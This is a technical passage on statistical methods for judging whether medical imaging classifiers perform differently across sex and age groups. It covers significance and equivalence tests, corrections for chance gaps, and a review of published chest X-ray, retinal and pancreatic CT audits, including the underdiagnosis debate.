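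| Number of groups | Average gap | Gap exceeded in 5% of test sets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The effect is often larger in practice because researchers usually get more groups by splitting the same test set. Splitting women and men each into young and old, with 25 diseased and 225 disease-free images per group, raises the average gap due to chance from 0.04 to 0.10.

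Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated six measures of the differences between groups, including highest minus lowest, and all six were too high on average. They recommend the variance of performance across groups, because its excess is the average squared standard error, which a researcher can subtract. Suppose four groups have AUROCs of 0.80, 0.84, 0.86 and 0.90, each with a standard error of 0.035. The variance is 0.0017, and subtracting the squared standard error, 0.0012, leaves 0.0005. The observed standard deviation across groups is therefore 0.042, but the best estimate of the true one is 0.023. If the subtraction gives a negative number, Lum and colleagues set it to zero.

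They also found that the usual bootstrap interval around such a figure can miss the true value far too often. Bootstrapping draws new samples from the test set, and each draw adds noise to the noise already in the data. In their simulation of 100 groups with the same true performance and 50 people each, none of 1,000 such 95% intervals contained the true variance of zero, even with the correction. Subtracting the noise from both stages raised the share of intervals containing the true variance to 99.7%. When the groups did differ, that share was 15% without correction, 68% with one correction and 95% with both.

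The correction can reverse a conclusion. For a model that predicts income from US census records, the uncorrected intervals suggested that sensitivity differed between age groups and between racial groups, but the doubly corrected intervals included zero. The smallest age group made up 0.1% of the people in that test set.

Lum and colleagues derived the second correction for proportions such as sensitivity, so AUROC would need its own version. Their measure is also a variance, so readers cannot compare it directly with the gaps reported in most published audits.

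### Tests for a difference

A significance test gives a p value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the measured one if the groups' true AUROCs are equal. By convention, researchers call a gap significant if the p value is below 0.05.

The standard test for two AUROCs comes from DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*. For each diseased image, it takes the share of disease-free images that score lower, and for each disease-free image, the share of diseased images that score higher. The spread of these shares gives the standard error, with no assumption about the shape of the scores. As the title suggests, the test can compare two diagnostic methods on the same patients, whose results are correlated. Women and men are different patients, so the correlation drops out, and the formula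 in MedCalc's *Comparison of ROC Curves*, a software guide, is short:

z = (women's AUROC − men's AUROC) ÷ √(SE<sub>w</sub>² + SE<sub>m</sub>²)

A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. With AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.85, and 50 diseased and 450 disease-free images in each group, z is −0.96 and the p value is 0.34. The DeLong method fails when a group's AUROC is exactly 1.0. Every diseased image then scores higher than every disease-free image, so all the shares are equal and the method gives a standard error of zero, even for a group of five men.

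The bootstrap uses repeated resampling instead of a formula. Each round draws a new test set of the same size from the original, with replacement, so some images appear more than once and others not at all, and then recalculates the AUROC difference. After a thousand or more rounds, the middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011), in their paper on *pROC*, a widely used software package, found that bootstrap and DeLong tests agree closely.

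A permutation test shuffles the patients' sex labels repeatedly and counts how often the shuffled data produce an AUROC gap as large as the real one. Shuffling also makes the groups alike in everything else, including prevalence and the spread of the scores, so a simple permutation test can give a significant result because of differences other than AUROC. To address this, *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020) divides the gap by its estimated standard error in every shuffle.

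Any of these tests will produce false alarms if researchers run enough of them. With 14 independent tests, one for each disease label, the chance of at least one p value below 0.05 is 51% when no true gap exists. The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 cutoff by the number of tests, which gives 0.0036 here. The Holm correction applies that cutoff to the smallest p value, 0.05 ÷ 13 to the next smallest, and so on, stopping at the first p value that misses its cutoff. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results instead of the chance of having any. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) is typical of careful current practice. It uses bootstrap intervals for each group's AUROC, DeLong tests of each group against everyone else, and a Bonferroni correction.

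*meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) packages most of these methods as free software for medical imaging. The user supplies a table of scores, diagnoses and patient details, and the program returns AUROCs with confidence intervals and significance tests. It uses DeLong intervals, except for groups of 50 or fewer and for AUROCs of 1.0, where it uses Newcombe's method. The significance tests are the permutation tests that DiCiccio and colleagues proposed, with a Holm correction.

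Comparing every pair of groups would take a great many tests once sex, age and scanner settings are combined, so meval compares each group only with its opposite. For example, it compares women under 25 with men aged 25 or over. A significant difference doesn't show whether sex or age is behind it, and the comparison leaves out women aged 25 or over and men under 25. These problems don't arise with a single yes-or-no split such as sex.

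Sutariya and Petersen tried the program on a skin cancer classifier and a chest X-ray classifier. Accuracy differed significantly between groups of skin images, but AUROC did not. The differences in accuracy mostly followed differences in prevalence. Between race groups in MIMIC-CXR, specificity (one minus the false positive rate) differed significantly for "No Finding", but AUROC did not. The X-ray test set had only 1,757 images, one per patient, so the comparison could have missed a moderate AUROC gap.

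### Several images of one patient

Keeping one image per patient avoids correlation between images of the same person, which the standard tests ignore. If a woman's unusual chest causes the network to misread one X-ray, it will probably cause the network to misread the next, so her second X-ray adds less information than an X-ray of somebody else. In the extreme case, duplicating every image in a test set would shrink the calculated standard error by about 30% without adding any information.

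According to *Evaluation of Risk Prediction with Hierarchical Data* (2023), the Hanley-McNeil and DeLong methods are appropriate only for independent observations, and Obuchowski later extended DeLong's method to clustered data. Another solution is to bootstrap by patient, which means resampling patients instead of images and including all the images from each patient drawn.

*Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation* (Pang, Ju and colleagues, 2023) compared the ordinary bootstrap with one that draws whole animals, using simulations modelled on a blood test for pigs, with 100 animals and six samples from each. A 95% interval should contain the true AUROC 95% of the time. Intervals from the ordinary bootstrap contained it only 74% to 82% of the time when lasting differences between animals made up 45% of the variation in results, and 55% to 65% of the time when they made up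 almost all of it. Drawing whole animals gave about 94% in every case. A classifier's scores for one patient's X-rays will not be similar to the same degree as one pig's blood results, but the ordinary bootstrap did well only when the differences between animals were close to zero.

### Resampling patients and recentring the gap

Lotfinia and colleagues resample patients and account for the upward bias in the gap between the highest and lowest group AUROCs. They draw the test patients with replacement 1,000 times. In each draw, they subtract each group's AUROC in the full test set from its AUROC in that draw, then take the highest of these differences minus the lowest.

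Suppose women have an AUROC of 0.80 and men 0.86 in the full test set, and one draw gives 0.82 and 0.85. The women's AUROC is 0.02 above its full-set value and the men's is 0.01 below, so the recentred gap for that draw is 0.03. Recentring removes the real difference between the groups and leaves only sampling noise. The average of the 1,000 recentred gaps is the gap expected from chance, and the p value is essentially the share of recentred gaps at least as large as the measured gap of 0.06.

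They also report a critical value, roughly the smallest gap that the test could call significant before correction for multiple tests:

critical value = average recentred gap + 1.645 × standard deviation of the recentred gaps

Because this treats the recentred gaps as normally distributed, it is slightly too low for two groups (0.09 instead of 0.10 in the earlier example). It is still useful to report beside a result. For race groups in MIMIC-CXR, the median AUROC gap across 117 classifiers was 0.060, but the median gap expected from chance was 0.046 and the median critical value was 0.082.

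To check the method, Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled the recorded race among the patients, keeping each patient's images together, so that any gap between the groups was pure chance. They did this 100 times and tested 13 findings with two networks each time. A sound test should give a p value below 0.05 in about 5% of cases. They compared patient resampling with a simpler test that uses only the number of images in each group:

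| Measure | False alarms, patients resampled | False alarms, images counted |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 6.2% | 13.3% |
| Sensitivity | 6.5% | 20.7% |
| False positive rate | 5.2% | 52.0% |

Counting images more than doubles the false alarms for AUROC and makes tests of the false positive rate nearly useless. The image-counting test for AUROC uses the Hanley-McNeil formula, so some of its extra false alarms may come from the formula's assumptions about the scores rather than from the repeated images.

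### The published gaps, tested again

Most published audits give no p values for their AUROC gaps. Lotfinia and colleagues looked at 22 audits and found that nine reported enough detail to test at least some gaps between patient groups, using the published figures and group sizes. Of 34 AUROC gaps, one was significant, a gap of 0.014 between women and men for "No Finding" in MIMIC-CXR, from the *MEDFAIR* benchmark. The smaller group had 17,743 images, so chance would produce a gap of only about 0.003. One skin cancer classifier had a gap of 0.15 between skin tones that was not significant, with 207 images in the smaller group.

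The evidence behind the one-in-34 figure is too narrow to judge the whole literature. Only four of the nine studies supplied AUROCs. Twenty of the 34 gaps come from one study of CT scans for pancreatic cancer, which tested ten versions of a network on the same patients, with 75 in the smallest age group. Those 20 gaps are close to one age result and one sex result, each repeated ten times. For chest X-rays, the 34 include only two sex gaps and no age gaps. The 22 studies are also not a systematic sample, because Lotfinia and colleagues chose them to cover different kinds of image.

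The test is rough because, without the original scores, it has to assume how they were distributed. In simulations with no true difference between groups, it gave false alarms up to 31% of the time in the least favourable setting. A more cautious version, which uses the largest variance an AUROC can have, kept false alarms below 9%. Under this version, none of the 34 gaps was significant. But when one group's true AUROC was 0.10 lower, the cautious version typically detected the difference in 37% of simulated studies, compared with 71% for the first version. The reanalysis is therefore good evidence that most of these 34 gaps could be due to chance, but poor evidence that they actually are.

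### Training runs and test patients

Many studies train the same network several times, with different random starting weights or a different split of the data, and report the spread of the results. That spread measures how much the gap depends on chance in training, but it gives little information about how much the gap depends on which patients happen to be in the test set.

Suppose a researcher trains a network 20 times and tests every version on the same patients, with 50 diseased and 450 disease-free images of each sex. The gaps average 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.01, so the standard error of the average across runs is 0.01 ÷ √20 = 0.002. This standard error reflects only the variation between training runs. If the sample happens to include several women whose disease is unusually faint, all 20 networks will do badly on them. Testing on a different sample of patients could still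 move the gap by about 0.10 either way.

Changing the test patients with each split helps, but 20 test sets drawn from the same pool provide less information than 20 independent ones because they share many patients.

A hospital that wants to know whether a finished classifier works equally well for its women and men needs to account for variation across patients. Someone who claims that a way of training causes a gap must also account for variation across training runs, since another run might give a different gap on the same patients. Lotfinia and colleagues did not retrain their classifiers when they resampled patients, so their p values account only for variation across test patients. Separately, they repeated some of the training with three random seeds. The highest and lowest race gaps in false positive rate among the three runs typically differed by 0.013, which is small compared with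 many of the gaps but not negligible.

### When a gap is not significant

A non-significant result may mean that there is no gap, or that the test set is too small to reveal one. If the true AUROCs are 0.85 and 0.80, again with 50 diseased and 450 disease-free images in each group, the difference would be significant in a DeLong test only about one time in six.

Hanley and McNeil warned about this in 1982 and published a table of the sample sizes needed. A study needs 176 diseased and 176 disease-free cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true AUROCs of 0.825 and 0.90, even with a one-sided test. By their formula, detecting a difference between 0.85 and 0.875 requires about 1,450 of each per group.

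Lotfinia and colleagues tested their method in a similar way, by adding random noise to the scores of the smallest shuffled race group. The test detected the gap 25% of the time when the noise produced a typical AUROC gap of 0.042, and 64% of the time when the typical gap was 0.078. They say that their non-significant gaps are not evidence of equal performance and call for equivalence tests.

An equivalence test assumes that the AUROC gap between groups is large enough to matter unless the data show otherwise. The researcher sets a margin, the largest gap that would be too small to matter, and usually runs two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* (2026) explains that this amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. With 50 diseased and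 450 disease-free images in each group, that interval extends 0.08 on either side of the measured difference, so even a measured difference of zero could not establish equivalence at a margin of 0.05.

If the true AUROC is 0.85 in both groups and 10% of images show the disease, a study needs about 410 diseased images per group for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence with a margin of 0.05, and about 2,600 with a margin of 0.02. Each group also needs nine times as many disease-free images, and every image should come from a different patient. These figures assume no true gap, so a researcher who expects a small one needs a larger study. If the true gap equals the margin, the test will declare equivalence only about 5% of the time, according to *Ready to ROC?* (2025), a tutorial on planning such studies.

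Researchers have to set the margin before they see the results, because the choice can decide whether they find equivalence. *Noninferiority and Equivalence Evaluation of Clinical Performance* (2016) compared ways of displaying mammograms for remote diagnosis. The AUROCs differed by at most 0.034. At a margin of 0.10, three of the six pairs of devices were equivalent, but at 0.05 the study could confirm equivalence in few of its comparisons on AUROC and the other measures. For patient groups, the margin should depend on how many missed diagnoses a given AUROC gap would cause, but Lotfinia and colleagues do not propose a figure.

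## Audits: the gaps reported by sex and age

An audit tests a trained classifier on each patient group separately, without changing the classifier or its training data. Chance alone makes some gap almost certain, so readers need to know how large the gap is, which group it favours and how much of it could be due to chance. This is hard to judge from the published audits, because they use different measures and age bands and often give no confidence intervals.

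### Sensitivity gaps in 2020

When Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues published *CheXclusion* in 2020, they knew of no earlier audit of chest X-ray classifiers by age. They trained a DenseNet-121 on each of three American collections and another on all three combined, then tested each network on a tenth of the data, from patients not used in its training. They compared sensitivity rather than AUROC, subtracting the lowest group's sensitivity from the highest group's for each label and averaging the differences over the labels.

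| Collection | Test images (approx.) | Average sex gap in sensitivity | Average age gap in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 22,000 | 0.062 | 0.270 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 37,000 | 0.072 | 0.245 |
| NIH | 11,000 | 0.190 | 0.413 |
| All three combined | 71,000 | 0.045 | 0.215 |

The age gaps are two to five times as large as the sex gaps, partly because the method compares five age bands but only two sexes, and some of the bands are tiny. Only about 110 of the NIH test images show a patient over 80. For emphysema in the NIH collection, the age gap was 1.00, which means the network found every case in one band and none in another. That is believable only if those bands had very few emphysema cases.

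The combined network had the smallest gaps, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suggest that pooling data from different hospitals reduces data-collection bias. But the networks are not directly comparable, because the combined one used only the eight labels that the collections share, and its larger test set reduced random variation in the measured gaps.

They also describe women as the least favoured sex in every collection. Sensitivity was lower for women than for men in 10 of 13 diseases in MIMIC-CXR, 8 of 14 in the NIH collection and 7 of 13 in CheXpert. But 7 of 13 is as close to an even split as possible, and 13 tosses of a fair coin would split 10 to 3 or more unevenly about 9% of the time. The direction of the gap also varied between diseases with the same proportion of women. In the NIH collection, women make up 45% of patients with consolidation, lung nodules and pneumothorax (air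 around a collapsed lung). Sensitivity for women was 0.155 lower than for men for consolidation and 0.079 lower for nodules, but 0.047 higher for pneumothorax.

In *CheXclusion*, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues tested whether each group's sensitivity gap for a label correlated with the group's share of the patients who had that label, in every collection. After a Bonferroni correction for 33 tests, six correlations were significant, five of them for age bands and none for sex, though the paper is often remembered for finding that gaps do not follow a group's share of the disease.

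This is weak evidence that numbers don't matter. With 14 labels, a correlation had to exceed about 0.76 to be significant, so the test could easily miss a moderate link. The significant correlations are also hard to interpret. An age band that supplies many of a disease's cases often has a high prevalence of it. That can raise the scores of patients in the band, and so the sensitivity at a shared threshold, without the model ranking those patients any better.

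### Ten COVID-19 detectors in Leeds

Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection*, compared AUROCs. They retrained ten published model designs on 20,515 X-rays from British National Health Service (NHS) hospitals and tested them on 11,204 X-rays from Leeds, which supplied no training data. The test set had 6,095 images of men (1,061 with COVID-19) and 5,108 of women (691 with COVID-19). The diagnoses came from PCR tests, which avoids errors from reading radiology reports, but an infected patient may have clear lungs.

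The overall AUROCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.78. The models did better on men, and the difference was significant for five of the ten. With a test set of this size and an AUROC of 0.75, the difference between the sexes has a standard error of about 0.014 if every image comes from a different patient, so chance would rarely produce a gap above 0.03.

Harkness and colleagues tested significance with a one-way analysis of variance, which compares the difference between groups with the spread of results inside each group. That spread apparently came from five versions of each model, trained on different parts of the data and all tested on the same Leeds patients. If so, the p values account for chance variation in training but not in the choice of test patients. All ten models were also tested on those patients, so the five significant results are not independent.

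Harkness and colleagues then tested whether the gap arose because other kinds of pneumonia, which look like COVID-19, might have been more common in one sex. With one exception, the models still did better on men after the researchers removed patients with those pneumonias. The gap also remained after they cropped the X-rays to the lungs, with one model detecting 75% of men's cases and 62% of women's.

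The study's suggested explanation is disease severity, since COVID-19 tends to be more severe in men. There is good evidence that severity affects the models' performance. In a Spanish dataset that radiologists had graded for severity, the best model missed 94% of mild cases, 70% of moderate ones and 33% of severe ones. If the women in Leeds had milder disease, that alone would lower their AUROC. But the Leeds images had no severity grades, so the explanation remains untested in the dataset where the gap appeared.

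The age results fit this explanation less well. COVID-19 is also more severe in old age, yet the models generally did best on patients aged 50 to 74, and the top models missed more cases among those aged 75 to 99. AUROC also differed by smoking history. The best model had an AUROC of 0.79 for people who had never smoked, 0.73 for former smokers and 0.51 for current smokers, which is about the same as guessing.

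### Chest X-ray classifiers since 2025

Rafferty and Rajan give the most straightforward AUROC figures by sex and age. They trained a DenseNet-161, a larger relative of DenseNet-121, on each of three collections separately, using only standard PA images, and averaged its AUROC over six labels. The table shows each group's AUROC, with the group's share of the images in brackets.

| Group | CheXpert | NIH | PadChest |
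|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.798 (34%) | 0.901 (45%) | 0.913 (53%) |
| Men | 0.853 (66%) | 0.933 (55%) | 0.958 (47%) |
| Under 40 | 0.597 (19%) | 0.851 (32%) | 0.682 (6%) |
| 40 to 64 | 0.883 (49%) | 0.938 (56%) | 0.966 (31%) |
| 65 and over | 0.746 (32%) | 0.612 (12%) | 0.824 (63%) |

In all three collections, AUROC is higher for men than for women and highest for the middle age band. Rafferty and Rajan's explanation is that the network does worse on groups with fewer images. The CheXpert results are consistent with this, but in PadChest, women and patients over 65 are the largest groups, and both have lower AUROCs than smaller groups.

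They trained each network once and give no confidence intervals. The test sets are small, with at most about 1,400 images for CheXpert, 3,100 for NIH and 2,100 for PadChest. By a rough calculation with Hanley and McNeil's formula, the CheXpert sex gap of 0.055 has a standard error of about 0.02, so it is probably more than chance. Men also have the higher AUROC in two other collections, which makes this more convincing. The CheXpert age gap of 0.286 is far too large for chance, even though comparing the highest and lowest of three age bands tends to widen the gap.

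The PadChest age figures are less reliable because pneumothorax counts for a sixth of every average but appears in very few images. After Rafferty and Rajan's filtering, the whole collection has 48 images with pneumothorax, so the test set has about five.

A simple check suggests that this has distorted the results. Patients over 65 have 63% of the images, so they supply roughly 39% of the pairs behind the overall AUROC. An AUROC of 0.824 for this group would mean that 17.6% of those pairs were in the wrong order. Even if every other pair were in the right order, the overall AUROC could not be much above 0.93, but it was 0.944. The most likely explanation is that the network did very badly on one or two labels with very few older patients, which pulled down the average for the whole age band.

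Vision-language models show a similar pattern by age but a weaker one by sex. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six of them on 8,950 images from MIMIC-CXR. All six are based on CLIP, which learned to match pictures with their captions. To score an X-ray for pneumonia, for instance, the researchers measured whether it matched a short text naming pneumonia more closely than one reporting no findings.

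The models' average AUROCs over six diseases ranged from 0.54 to 0.83. Results varied by model, but gaps between age groups recurred, while those between women and men seemed smaller. Sourget and colleagues calculated bootstrap intervals and warn that the results for patients aged 18 to 25 are uncertain because few of them had each disease. The weakest model, at 0.54, did little better than guessing, and guessing for every patient would produce no gap between groups.

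They also trained small networks to predict a patient's sex from each model's internal summary of the X-ray. These reached AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.97, so all six models carried information about sex. Since the sex gaps were small, this means a model can encode a patient's sex without performing very differently for women and men.

### Retinal scans and pancreatic tumours

The same contrast between age and sex appears in retinal imaging. *OphMAE* describes a foundation model for retinal scans, a network trained first on many unlabelled images and then on a smaller labelled set. In its developers' tests, AUROC was typically similar for women and men, but usually lower for patients aged 75 or over than for those aged 45 to 64.

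The age gap in false positive rates was widest for glaucoma, age-related macular degeneration and posterior vitreous detachment (the gel inside the eye pulling away from the retina), where the older group's rate was more than four times the younger group's. All three conditions become more common with age, so we would expect older patients to get higher scores, which lead to more false positives when both groups share a threshold. The developers add that older eyes often have other changes that complicate the image. The lower AUROCs suggest that these changes contribute to the gap, since a shift in scores alone would not affect AUROC. Women generally had lower false positive rates than men, with the main exception being drusen, small deposits under the retina.

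*BenchX* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models for pancreatic tumours on 85,355 CT scans from six sets of hospitals. It examined sex and age most closely in one American set, with 2,198 scans of women and 1,744 of men, and found small differences by sex and large ones by age. Its main measure was F1, which, unlike AUROC, rises with prevalence, so gaps in F1 can partly reflect differences in how common tumours are in each group. The table shows the results for nnU-Net, one of the stronger models, with tumour shares calculated from the published figures.

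| Age | Scans with a tumour | Sensitivity | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or under | 8% | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| 21 to 40 | 20% | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 41 to 60 | 43% | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 61 to 80 | 85% | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.84 |
| Over 80 | 99% | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.92 |

The first and last rows are almost uninformative because the youngest band has only two scans with a tumour and the oldest has only two without one. F1 rises by 30 points from the 21–40 band to the 61–80 band, but the share of scans with a tumour also rises, from 20% to 85%. If half of the scans in each band had a tumour, the same sensitivities and false positive rates would give F1 scores of 0.64 and 0.76, so the difference in prevalence accounts for more than half of the gap between these bands.

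The sex differences shrink in the same way. Another model, U-Net, had an F1 of 0.72 for women and 0.78 for men, but the average of its sensitivity and specificity was 0.686 for both. Chen and colleagues label that average "AUC", but it comes from a single threshold, so it is not an AUROC in the usual sense.

Some age difference remains after these corrections, since nnU-Net finds fewer of the tumours in younger adults. Chen and colleagues think that a smaller pancreas makes tumours harder to outline. The timing of the contrast dye may also contribute. In the same hospitals, even the best models scored about 15 to 30 points lower on sensitivity and F1 when scans were taken early, while the dye was still in the arteries, than when they were taken later. If younger patients had more of these early scans, timing would confound the age comparison.

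### Radiologists as a yardstick

One way to find out whether a group's images are harder to read is to show them to radiologists. Yang and colleagues made this comparison in their 2025 *Science Advances* paper on CheXzero. They found that, compared with board-certified radiologists, vision-language models consistently underdiagnosed groups such as women and Black patients, and Black women even more.

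If radiologists find the disease equally well in women and men, the signs must be visible in the images of both, and harder images cannot be the whole reason for a model's gap. But this comparison measures missed disease, which depends on the threshold. Suppose radiologists find 80% of cases in each sex, with false alarms for 10% of healthy patients. A model finds 80% of cases in men and 70% in women, with false alarms for 10% of healthy men and 5% of healthy women. The model misses more cases in women than the radiologists do, but if its scores follow normal curves, its AUROC is about 0.93 for men and 0.94 for women. It ranks women's images just as well as men's, and a lower threshold for women would find the missing cases.

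A radiologist's yes-or-no readings give only one point on an ROC curve, so to compare AUROCs, radiologists would have to rate their confidence about each image. Harkness and colleagues compare their best model's AUROC of 0.78 with 0.71 for radiologists in another study. But the patients were different and the comparison is not split by sex, so it does not show whether women's X-rays are harder to read.

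Radiologists are also an imperfect measure of difficulty. In Rafferty and Rajan's study, two radiologists disagreed about whether the recorded label was right for 24 of 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 23 of 120 from CheXpert. Usually one saw the labelled disease and the other saw nothing wrong or could not make it out. An image may also be hard for a network but not for a radiologist, because the network often gets a much smaller copy. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues shrank their images to 256 by 256 pixels, which could erase a faint sign of disease.

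If the radiologists had also done worse on women, the result would have been harder to interpret, because the disease might have been less visible in women, or the diagnoses used to score the radiologists' answers might have been less accurate for women.

### Sex gaps beside age gaps

The table lists the main audits. Some group sizes are estimated from the test set's size and each group's share of the images.

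| Audit | Classifiers | Test images | Measure | Sex gap | Age gap | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues | DenseNet-121 on three X-ray collections | 11,000 to 37,000 each, 41% to 48% women | Sensitivity | 0.062 to 0.190, direction varies by disease | 0.245 to 0.413 | Five training runs |
| Harkness and colleagues | Ten COVID-19 detectors | 6,095 men, 5,108 women | AUROC | Men higher, significant for 5 of 10 | Significant, ages 50 to 74 generally best | Apparently five training runs |
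| Rafferty and Rajan | DenseNet-161 on three X-ray collections | At most 1,400 to 3,100 each, 34% to 53% women | AUROC | Men higher by 0.032 to 0.055 | 0.284 to 0.326 | None given |
| Sourget and colleagues | Six vision-language models | 8,950 | AUROC | Smaller | Larger | Bootstrap intervals |
| *OphMAE* | Retinal foundation model | At most 11,500 of women, 8,700 of men | Ratio of AUROCs | Close to 1 | Usually below 1 for ages 75 and over | None given |
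| Chen and colleagues | 12 pancreatic tumour models | 2,198 of women, 1,744 of men | F1 | Mostly under 0.10 | 0.30 for nnU-Net, ages 21 to 40 against 61 to 80 | None given |

Age gaps are usually larger than sex gaps, across different organs and kinds of model. Using small age bands and subtracting the lowest group's score from the highest exaggerate this difference, but don't fully explain it. The retinal audit compared only two age groups and two sexes, and the age gap was still larger. This is unsurprising because an 80-year-old's scan differs from a 30-year-old's in far more ways than a woman's differs from that of a man her age.

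Sex gaps are less consistent than age gaps. The two chest X-ray audits that give a clear direction, by Harkness and colleagues and by Rafferty and Rajan, both found a higher AUROC for men. The direction changes for some individual findings, such as consolidation and pneumothorax in the NIH collection, and in retinal imaging men usually have the higher false positive rate. These reversals are in sensitivity and false positive rates, so they may not reflect differences in how well the models rank patients.

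### What audits cannot show about cause

An audit compares groups that differ in many ways at once. In CheXpert, women have a lower AUROC and fewer images than men. The 0.055 gap could come from the smaller number of images, in which case collecting more images of women might help, but it could also come from milder disease or more label errors among those women. In PadChest, women are the majority and still have the lower AUROC, so a gap can occur without a group being outnumbered, though the number of images may still have contributed to the gap in CheXpert.

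Audits can rule out some explanations if the records are detailed enough. Harkness and colleagues knew which patients had other kinds of pneumonia, so they could test whether those cases explained the sex gap. Rafferty and Rajan kept only PA images, so a difference in the share of bedside images cannot explain the gaps they found. Severity is harder to rule out because few datasets record it. Older patients also differ from younger ones in their other illnesses, treatments and reasons for having the scan.

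Finding similar gaps in many models adds less evidence than the number of models suggests. If ten detectors are tested on the same patients, anything unusual about those patients can affect all ten results. If the detectors were also trained on the same images, any imbalance in those images can affect them all. Agreement among them makes a flaw in one particular design an unlikely cause, but it doesn't show whether the gap comes from the data or the disease. None of these audits varied the proportion of women or older patients in the training data while holding everything else constant, so they don't show how the same network would have scored if it had been trained on more of these patients.

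## Comparisons within one hospital, view and age band

An AUROC gap between women and men may come from differences in their hospitals, X-ray views or ages. Researchers check this by comparing groups only where these other factors are equal, which statisticians call adjustment. In the largest study of this kind, nearly all the sex gaps in chest X-ray AUROC were too small to distinguish from chance within a single hospital, but many of the age gaps remained.

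### Two ways to adjust

Suppose a classifier gives diseased images the same spread of scores at every age, but gives higher scores to disease-free images of patients over 60, because many of them show other illnesses. For both sexes, a diseased image outscores a disease-free one with probability 0.90 if the disease-free patient is under 60 and 0.80 if that patient is older. But 70% of the disease-free women are over 60, compared with 40% of the disease-free men, so the women's AUROC is 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.80 = 0.83 and the men's is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.86.

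Stratification means splitting the test set into groups, here two age bands, and comparing women with men within each. In this example, the gap is zero in both bands. Resampling means drawing a new test set from the old one so that the groups match. If the researcher draws younger disease-free women twice as often as before and older ones 0.57 times as often, 40% of the disease-free women in the new set are over 60, and the AUROC for women rises to 0.86.

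Each stratum has fewer images than the full test set, so chance produces larger AUROC gaps within it. Resampling keeps the test set large by repeating images, but the repeats add no information.

### The underdiagnosis dispute

Adjustment became a central issue after *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reported that networks wrongly labelled sick patients as healthy more often in some groups than in others. The study used much the same networks as *CheXclusion* but considered only the label "No Finding", which marks an X-ray with no recorded disease. A false positive for this label is a sick patient labelled as healthy, and the underdiagnosis rate is the share of sick patients to whom this happens.

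In MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, women had a higher underdiagnosis rate than men. Among age bands, the rate was highest for patients under 20 in MIMIC-CXR and for those aged 20 to 40 in CheXpert. In the NIH collection, the rate was higher for men than for women, and highest for patients over 80 among age bands. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suggest that small numbers may partly explain this reversal, and note that the NIH hospital admits only patients with illnesses under study there.

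In groups where the network more often called sick patients healthy, it generally called fewer healthy patients sick. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as evidence of selective underdiagnosis, since random noise would raise both kinds of error. However, the same pattern appears at a shared threshold if the network scores everyone in a group as somewhat more likely to be healthy, and the AUROC for that group can be just as good as for the others.

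Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, objected that the groups had different proportions of healthy patients. In CheXpert, 7% to 9% of women over 40 had the "No Finding" label, depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% of women under 40.

Suppose a certain kind of X-ray is five times as common among healthy patients as among sick ones. In a group where 7% are healthy, a patient with this X-ray has a 27% chance of being healthy. In a group where 15% are healthy, the chance is 47%. At a threshold of 0.4, an accurate network that can tell the groups apart would call patients with this X-ray healthy in the second group but not in the first. Some of these patients are sick, so the second group gets more false positives (sick patients called healthy).

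Bernhardt and colleagues also objected that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had split each collection at random, so the test labels contained the same errors as the training labels. Suppose doctors overlook a disease more often in women, and those women's images are labelled "No Finding". If a network learns to miss the same cases, its output matches the test labels and the error doesn't show up as a gap. If it detects the disease, its output contradicts the labels and its score for women is worse. Adjusting for age or prevalence can't fix this, and Bernhardt and colleagues concluded that somebody would have to relabel the images. They argued only that the experiment couldn't distinguish a biased network from biased data, not that the networks were fair.

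In a second letter, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) also objected that the study had not dealt with confounders. The study team replied to both letters in the same journal, *Nature Medicine*, that year.

The 2021 paper had already acknowledged some of these problems. It says that the labels may contain doctors' biases, that nobody had checked the labelling software by patient group, and that AUROCs should not be expected to match across ages because the task may be harder at some ages. It also reports that, among patients the network called healthy, women and younger patients were less likely to be sick than men and older patients, as would be expected if more women and younger patients were healthy to begin with.

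Researchers still disagreed about how much a gap in the underdiagnosis rate shows. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that the gap matters whatever the prevalence, because a sick patient whom the network classifies as healthy may wait longer for care. That is a good argument for measuring the rate, but it does not establish that the network performs less well on one group's images, which is what AUROC gaps are used to assess.

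Two of the original authors re-examined the labels in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*. They cite checks against radiologists in which the software's "No Finding" label had an F1 score of only 0.54 in MIMIC-CXR and 0.77 in CheXpert. A radiologist on their team also relabelled 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the software had marked "No Finding". Relabelling reports can catch a disease that the report mentions and the software missed, but not one that the first radiologist overlooked, which is the error Bernhardt and colleagues had in mind.

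### Test sets balanced by race, age and disease

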